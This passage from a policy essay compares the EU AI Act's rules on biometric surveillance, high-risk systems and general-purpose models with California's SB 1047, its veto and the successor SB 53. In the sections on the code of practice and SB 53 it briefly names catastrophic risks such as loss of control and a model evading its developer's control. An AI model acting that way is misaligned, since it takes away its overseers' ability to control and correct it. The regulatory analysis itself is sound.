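- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of the 16 offences, which include murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime.

Before police can use real-time biometric identification in public spaces, the national parliament must pass a law allowing it. That law can permit less than the Act does, or nothing at all. A police force must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person it is already looking for. A judge or authority must approve each use and limit the time, place and people covered, and the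 police must notify two supervisory authorities. If the police start using the system in an emergency and are then refused permission, they must stop and delete everything they collected. Nobody may make a decision that has harmful legal effects on a person, such as an arrest, based only on a match.

EDRi, a civil-liberties network, agreed that these conditions were narrower than governments had wanted. But it objected that they could still lead to mass surveillance, and its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska described the Act as a step to "legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc" (EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023)). The law professor Douwe Korff called the result only an "in-principle prohibition", according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

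Jakubowska's argument resembles the ACLU's fear that Washington State's law would legitimise facial recognition. But the EU's ban, like the Massachusetts bill and unlike Washington's law, forbids whatever it does not allow. It gives the police no new power by itself, because each country has to legislate first, and it leaves bans in other EU laws in place. Those laws already allowed the police to process biometric data only if this was strictly necessary and national law authorised it. "Legalise" is therefore too strong a word for what the text does, though it is more plausible as a prediction, because a government that wants live facial recognition now has a template for its law and can say that the EU has approved the conditions.

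National security is a bigger gap than the listed exceptions, because the Act does not apply to it. If a government treats surveillance of a protest as national security, the police need no permission under the Act and do not have to register anything. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle "was one of the toughest and we lost it". Lawyers disagree about the consequences. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes that the EU's highest court has interpreted national security narrowly and has held companies to EU law even when they work for the security services. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, replies that such protections mostly work after the violation.

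The negotiators also agreed to ban employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the police and border authorities may still do so. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Software that sorts people by race, religion or politics is banned too, but the ban does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired images for police work. EDRi thought it illogical to exclude policing and migration from the ban on emotion recognition, because it considered the technology most harmful there. The exclusion is easier to understand as a bargain. Employers and schools did not take part in the talks, whereas the Council represents governments, which run the police and border authorities and could accept bans on other people's uses without giving up much themselves.

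Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December, and officials wrote much of the legal text in the following weeks. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the European Parliament, objected to changes the Council drew up on 22 December. She called the final version an "attack on civil rights" that could allow biometric identification on a scale otherwise known only from authoritarian states, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, had described "narrow exceptions".

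### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed sensitive uses, such as monitoring students, and treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. This rule was simple, but it imposed the same duties for a program that rejects job applicants as for one that puts their applications into a standard layout.

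During the negotiations, legislators added a filter, which is now Article 6(3). Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies if the provider intends the system to do at least one of the following:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
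- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using personal data. Software that ranks job applicants by their personal data is therefore high-risk, but software that only reformats their applications may not be.

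The provider makes this judgement itself and does not need anyone's approval before selling the system, but it must document its assessment, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in the EU database. The Commission can add conditions to the filter if it has reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, and must delete conditions if evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. Neither change may lower the overall level of protection.

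In September 2023, 118 organisations, including EDRi, Amnesty International and the European consumer association BEUC, asked legislators to remove the filter. They argued that companies subject to the law would get to decide "whether or not it should apply to them", and BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) blamed corporate lobbying. Parliament's legal service had similar doubts. In a working document obtained by Maggiore and colleagues, it wrote that the filter left companies "a high level of subjectivity" and seemed to conflict with the Act's general aim. Press reports called this document a legal opinion. But according to the correspondence in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Parliament told a member of the public who requested it that the service had given no formal opinion, only an informal document.

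Parliament's lead negotiators kept the filter despite these doubts and revised its conditions, as Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported. They agreed on wording for Article 6 in October.

Industry wanted the law to reserve its strictest duties for "truly high-risk applications", in the words of CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies. The filter serves that aim, and the case for it is reasonable. Regulators with limited staff gain little from supervising software that reformats documents, and making every provider wait for an official decision might be worse than imposing the duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. The Act required these guidelines, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the draft dates from May. Until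 it appeared, providers had to interpret phrases such as "narrow procedural task" with little official help.

The critics are right about the incentive, since a provider saves money by deciding that its system is not high-risk, and the people a wrong decision might harm have no part in making it. Registration is therefore the most useful safeguard, because it lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves. An authority will not ask for the paperwork on a system it does not know about. When legislators later considered deleting the registration duty, civil-society groups that had opposed the filter had to defend this condition of it. More than 50 organisations and experts asked legislators to keep the duty, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*.

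### Rules for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for the models behind them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not fit this approach well because they can serve thousands of uses that their developers did not plan. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, register their models before putting them on the European market, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they used for training.

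CCIA Europe wanted to return to the original approach of regulating only high-risk uses. *Byte by byte* (2023), a study of lobbying from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, found that technology companies had disproportionate access to senior officials that year. It concluded that they had largely succeeded in preventing rules for these models. The study came out in November, before the final talks, and the December deal did include binding rules. This suggests that the companies' access got them less than the group feared.

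European start-ups had more success with their own governments. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to catch up with much larger American companies, both opposed binding rules for models. President Emmanuel Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and the German non-profit LAION, which supports open-source AI, lobbied too, as Chun and colleagues note. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed the Council to replace the rules for models with codes of conduct. The French delegation had also warned the other governments that companies might move to places where "fundamental rights did not play a role". Opposition to strict rules therefore came both from the American laboratories and from governments that wanted European companies to compete with them.

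The negotiators settled this dispute within the first 22 hours, before they turned to the police. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. The agreement has two levels of duty:

| | Most general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Policy on copyright and summary of training material | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | No | Yes |
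| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | Yes |
| Open-source models | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to Chun and colleagues, Parliament demanded a compute threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> and the Commission demanded 10<sup>26</sup>, so the agreed figure is a factor of ten from each.

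A common estimate of training computation multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

which is below the threshold. Twice as many parameters with the same text would bring it to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above.

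The burden of proof depends on whether a model exceeds the threshold. If it does, the developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify the designation. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, include test results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

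Both sides could defend this arrangement. Parliament got binding duties for the models it worried about most. France, Germany and Italy got a threshold that few models had crossed in December 2023, lighter duties for developers below it, and codes that developers could use to comply with the law but not to replace it. Critics could still object that the threshold covered too little or too much, because computation is an imperfect measure of danger. It can miss a small model made dangerous by its training data and include a large one that is harmless.

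The threshold also becomes stricter or looser over time without a vote. As companies spend more on training, more models cross it, including some from developers the negotiators had hoped to spare. As training methods improve, models below the threshold become as capable as those that once exceeded it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. American frontier-model laws set a higher threshold.

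### The code of practice

Parliament's negotiators insisted that, until the EU publishes technical standards, developers of models with systemic risk be allowed to use a code of practice to show that they comply. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of law, but the codes became a way of applying the law, and bargaining over the duties continued after the Act was in force.

The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. About a thousand participants from companies, academia and civil-society groups commented on successive drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

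The biggest dispute during drafting was about which risks these developers must assess. The third draft, of March 2025, required them to assess a short list of risks, including biological weapons and loss of human control, but made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. Members of Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights alongside public health, safety and security, so the code could not make assessing them optional. The final code kept a list of four risks that every such developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers were also to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

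Catastrophic-risk groups got most of what they wanted from that list. Civil-liberties groups got a requirement that developers look for the harms these groups care about, but each developer decides whether its model poses them. The two kinds of safety advocate competed for space in the same document. Groups that monitor lobbying also complained that developers had separate workshops where they could discuss the drafts with the experts.

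Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe complained that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

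Signing the code adds less to a company's obligations than a new law would, because the Act's duties apply whether it signs or not. A signatory gets a recognised way to meet those duties and can expect regulators to check mainly whether it follows the code. Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright, the chapters it did not sign.

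## How amendments to California's SB 1047 changed its supporters and opponents

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill and amended it repeatedly to win over its critics. Anthropic, which had refused to support an earlier version, decided that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI, the main business associations and several members of Congress still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

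An author who makes concessions by amendment asks opponents which provisions they object to, then removes or softens them. This wins over some opponents but not others. On the scale of strictness, an opponent that expects no rule if the bill fails will accept any bill less than twice as strict as its ideal. Suppose the author cuts a bill from 8 to 5. A company with an ideal of 3 accepts anything below 6, so it switches sides. A company with an ideal of 2 accepts only bills below 4, so it stays opposed even though it prefers the new text to the old. A company that wants no state law has an ideal of 0, so no amendment will win it over.

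### The bill as introduced

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. In its first version, the California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to models with similar performance. It aimed to prevent the following harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
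- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other threats of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would make such harms much easier to cause. One way to do this was to show that the model would perform worse on the relevant tests than a model that plainly lacked dangerous capabilities, but this didn't help a company whose new model was meant to outperform all earlier ones. The developer then had to certify its reasoning to the state under penalty of perjury.

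A developer that could not rule out the danger had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and prevent catastrophic harm. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the safeguards would work and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and audit its own compliance, using outside auditors "as appropriate". It could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

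A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, issue standards, accredit outside auditors and charge fees to cover its costs. The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. Courts could order a company to delete a model, but only if harm had occurred or was imminent. They could also impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

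The division would also draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people a model had injured, directing jurors to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was compared with those of similar companies. Other parts of the bill had less to do with catastrophes. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, developers and cloud companies would have to publish uniform prices, and the state would plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

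### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors included two catastrophic-risk groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (later renamed Encode). The third, Economic Security California Action, had a broader complaint about large technology companies. In its *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, accused them of putting profits over the public interest. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, according to LAist, Elon Musk and whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI.

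Most large developers opposed the bill. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote in a letter that it would endanger open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and lead to different rules in different places (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Meta publishes many of its models, and anyone who downloads one can copy or modify it, so Meta could not switch off every copy or prevent every misuse. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Some academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also opposed the bill.

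Prominent members of Wiener's party also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and other Californians in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

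The bill had already changed substantially by the time Anthropic took a formal position. Wiener had limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In June, an analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments that made the bill stricter in some ways, by ending the exemption for models that developers judged safe in advance and requiring outside audits from 2028.

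On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee a letter labelled "support if amended". The company promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them. Wiener therefore could not know how many concessions short of the full list would be enough.

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to punish a company for an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its executives had spent months writing their own policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might easily require the wrong precautions.

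Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Every developer of a covered model would have to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but could decide what to put in it. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, but that an AI developer can train its model to refuse.

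Deterrence is weaker when the harm is catastrophic, because a company may not have enough money to pay for the damage and compensation cannot bring back the dead. Anthropic wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose to take no precautions against it "at their own peril", but the public would also be at risk. The strongest argument for Anthropic's approach is that precautions required by an inexperienced agency might not prevent the catastrophe either.

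The appropriations committee passed an amended bill 11 to 3 on 15 August. The table compares the July text with Anthropic's requests and the final bill. It draws on Anthropic's letters and on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the official digest and history.

| Subject | Text before August | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | New agency to set standards | Abolish it | Abolished, but another agency and a nine-member board kept some powers |
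| Penalties before any harm | Large penalties possible | Only for missing, ignored or dishonest protocols, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before harm |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Quality of the protocol to count in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with liability linked to the protocol's quality |
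| False statements to the state | Perjury | Remove criminal penalties | Statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None | From 2026 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Direct employees only | Includes contractors |

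Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The August changes also tightened the bill by bringing outside audits forward two years. Anthropic had wanted the state's Government Operations Agency to be allowed only to raise the threshold for covered models, but the final text let the agency update the definition every year with the board's approval.

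On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the company's own proposal and the original bill. Anthropic (2024) believed that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". The company liked the requirement that every large developer adopt a protocol and be honest about it, because some competitors had no such policy and nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable.

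Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about how officials would use their powers. Auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its general language about reasonable care, so an audit could lose focus on the main safety issues. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. His letter also listed requests the legislature had not met, such as dropping the identity checks and allowing more time to report incidents.

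LAist counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which overstates the position in Amodei's letter to Newsom. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and he discussed what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Anthropic had received only some of the changes it asked for, and it gave less support than it had offered. Its qualified approval was still useful to Wiener, because a company that would have to comply with the bill had told the governor that it could.

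Anthropic also had a commercial reason to like the amended bill, much as Microsoft did in Washington State. It already had a safety policy, and the bill would have made its competitors write one too. Anthropic became more critical of SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed the successor bill and contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. That description fits the July text better than the final one, since Amodei's letter had said that each company would decide the details of its protocol.

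### Opponents the amendments did not move

Some published lists wrongly count OpenAI among the supporters of SB 1047. On the same day as Amodei's letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter with the word "OPPOSE" in its subject line. The mistake may come from the letter's friendly tone, since OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development and the intent behind some provisions. It may also come from former employees' support for the bill. Two days after Kwon's letter, they sent their own appeal, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They warned that OpenAI and its competitors might create systems that could help someone carry out unprecedented cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

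OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating frontier models at all. Kwon argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but that states could still address narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

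Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, because Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and the new board responsibility for national-security risks. But Wiener could not have met that objection by changing a few clauses, because only a federal law would have satisfied OpenAI, and a state senator could not pass one.

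OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about what would happen if the bill failed. Kwon cited President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress as signs of federal progress. Amodei agreed that the federal government might be the best place to handle these risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. Someone who expects federal progress, as Kwon did, can wait for a better law, but if Congress is unlikely to act in time, the alternative to SB 1047 is probably no law at all. More than two years later, Congress had still not passed a law addressing these risks.

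The amendments did not satisfy the members of Congress either. On 19 August they wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging the added "flexibility and clarity" but objecting that "substantial problems" remained with the bill's underlying structure (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

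Criticism that the amendments weakened the bill was milder. Under a headline about California weakening it, Zeff reported that the amended bill gave the state less power to hold AI laboratories to account. The sponsors still campaigned for it, and Olle called the Assembly's vote a "watershed moment". The sponsors had no stricter bill in prospect, unlike the ACLU in Washington State, which was holding out for a moratorium. Even without the Frontier Model Division, the bill would have given California binding rules on catastrophic risk where it had none.

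### The votes

The amendments did not make the bill more popular in the legislature. On 21 May, the Senate passed an earlier and in most respects stricter version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly later passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and another 13 members who had answered that morning's roll call did not vote on it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Senate approved the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9. Press releases from Wiener's office give slightly different totals, 49 to 15 for the Assembly vote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 for the final Senate vote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

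The most likely explanation is that the opposition organised late. Few people outside the field had heard of the bill in May, but by August OpenAI, Meta, the chambers of commerce and members of Congress were all campaigning against it. Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters, who he thought had underestimated the danger of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Amendments in March or April might have prevented some of this opposition, but by August many opponents had taken public positions.

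### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 of 40 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly were six short.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Contrary to OpenAI's position, he also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a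 large system performed them, because it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

If Newsom's objection is taken at face value, he wanted a different kind of law, closer to the part of the EU's AI Act that regulates high-risk uses. He had some grounds for the objection, which also applies to the EU's compute threshold. In the previous month he had signed more than a dozen bills about specific AI risks, which suggests that he really did prefer to regulate particular problems. If he had only wanted an excuse, he could have argued that there was no problem to solve or that the state should leave the matter to Washington. Either argument would have pleased the industry, but he rejected both.

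Newsom's reasons are less convincing when applied to the harms the bill covered. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon is not using it in a hospital, a court or any other setting that a law would list as high-risk. The danger comes from what the model can do, so a rule based on uses could easily miss it. If small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to extend the bill to them, and the bill already let the state update its definition of a covered model each year. The focus on large models, which Newsom criticised, also spared start-ups, including many of the companies opponents said they were worried about, and Amodei had mentioned this in the bill's favour.

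Wiener thought the veto message was inconsistent, complaining that it criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. People who suspect a political motive can point to the pressure on Newsom. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted that the veto came amid staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, and Newsom mentioned in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Objecting that the bill ignored small models let him side with the industry while sounding as if he wanted more protection. On the same day, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails".

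CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill, which it said would have stifled innovation. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

The best evidence about Newsom's motives came a year later, when he signed a successor bill that also selects models by the computation used to train them. If he had found that method unacceptable, he would have had the same reason to veto the second bill. The successor imposes lighter duties, mainly disclosure, so he may have objected more to SB 1047's strictness than to how it selected models. His veto message gives this reading some support, since he complained of "stringent standards" and asked for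 rules based on evidence about how AI systems are developing. His objection to the threshold could still have been sincere, because a governor may accept a crude way of choosing companies when they only have to publish information, but reject it when they face lawsuits and mandatory audits.

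## Disclosure rules as common ground in California, New York and Illinois

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener proposed a compromise that left out the most disputed duties, such as a legal standard of care tied to liability for catastrophes, and kept some that most parties could accept. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California enacted these rules as SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then approved similar laws.

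A disclosure rule adds little burden for a laboratory that already has a public safety policy, because the laboratory mainly has to publish whatever else the law requires. Catastrophic-risk groups get a written promise that they can hold each company to. The rule also does not require agreement on how safe a model must be before its release, which Wiener and most of the industry could not reach in 2024.

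### The governor's working group

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the experts Newsom appointed after the veto, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the reviewers of their draft in March 2025. The experts published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

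The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI laboratories also know more about their products than anyone else, so the group wanted them to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangers in good faith even when the company has broken no law, since releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be legal. Outsiders would check the companies' claims, an approach known as "trust but verify".

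In July, Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and the CalCompute public computing cluster. The Senate had already passed the earlier version 37–0, so that vote is not evidence of support for the disclosure rules. Two Assembly committees then approved the new version with no votes against it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill twice, both times under the title *SB 53* (2025). The first analysis was for a hearing on 16 July, at which the committee proposed several amendments to make the bill stricter. These included yearly outside audits from 2030, a date that would give the new business of AI auditing time to grow. The second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, describes a bill that legislators had since weakened "to address opposition concerns".

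### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from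 information that people can easily find elsewhere, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

Large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
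- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against employees who work on safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give the person who made one monthly updates.

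SB 53 lets a large developer decide which tests to run and how much risk to accept, but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. Breaking that framework, failing to publish a required document and failing to report an incident each carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law therefore goes a little beyond disclosure by making voluntary promises binding, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so any weakening would at least be visible.

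### The September amendments

The table compares the bill before and after the changes that legislators made in early September.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which a developer has the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |
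| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Theft of a model | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general can make them | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
| City and county rules on frontier models | No preemption | Preemption |

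SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it applies to. It equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, and less for larger companies. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. Penalties under SB 53 can add up, but it would take many violations to reach a sum that mattered to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new enforcement rules "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047.

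The committee also noted that with contractors excluded, the whistleblower rules no longer protect outside auditors or red-teamers, the specialists companies hire to make their models misbehave. These people see a model's dangers firsthand and depend on the developer for their next contract.

The same analysis records where each group stood on 11 September:

| Position | Groups |
|---|---|
| Sponsors | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
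| Support | More than 50 organisations, including Anthropic, the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and the University of California |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet, Insights Association |
| Oppose | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, Business Software Association, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation |

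OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents, though large companies can let their trade associations take positions for them. The supporters are a wider coalition than the bill's subject would suggest, including unions, children's groups and a few privacy organisations as well as groups focused on catastrophic risk.

The amendments did not change the main trade groups' formal positions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in both July and September, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies remained "oppose unless amended" throughout. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments were only days old. But a group can soften its opposition without changing its formal position, and the person Wiener most needed to persuade was Newsom, who signed SB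 53 later in September.

### Complaints from both sides

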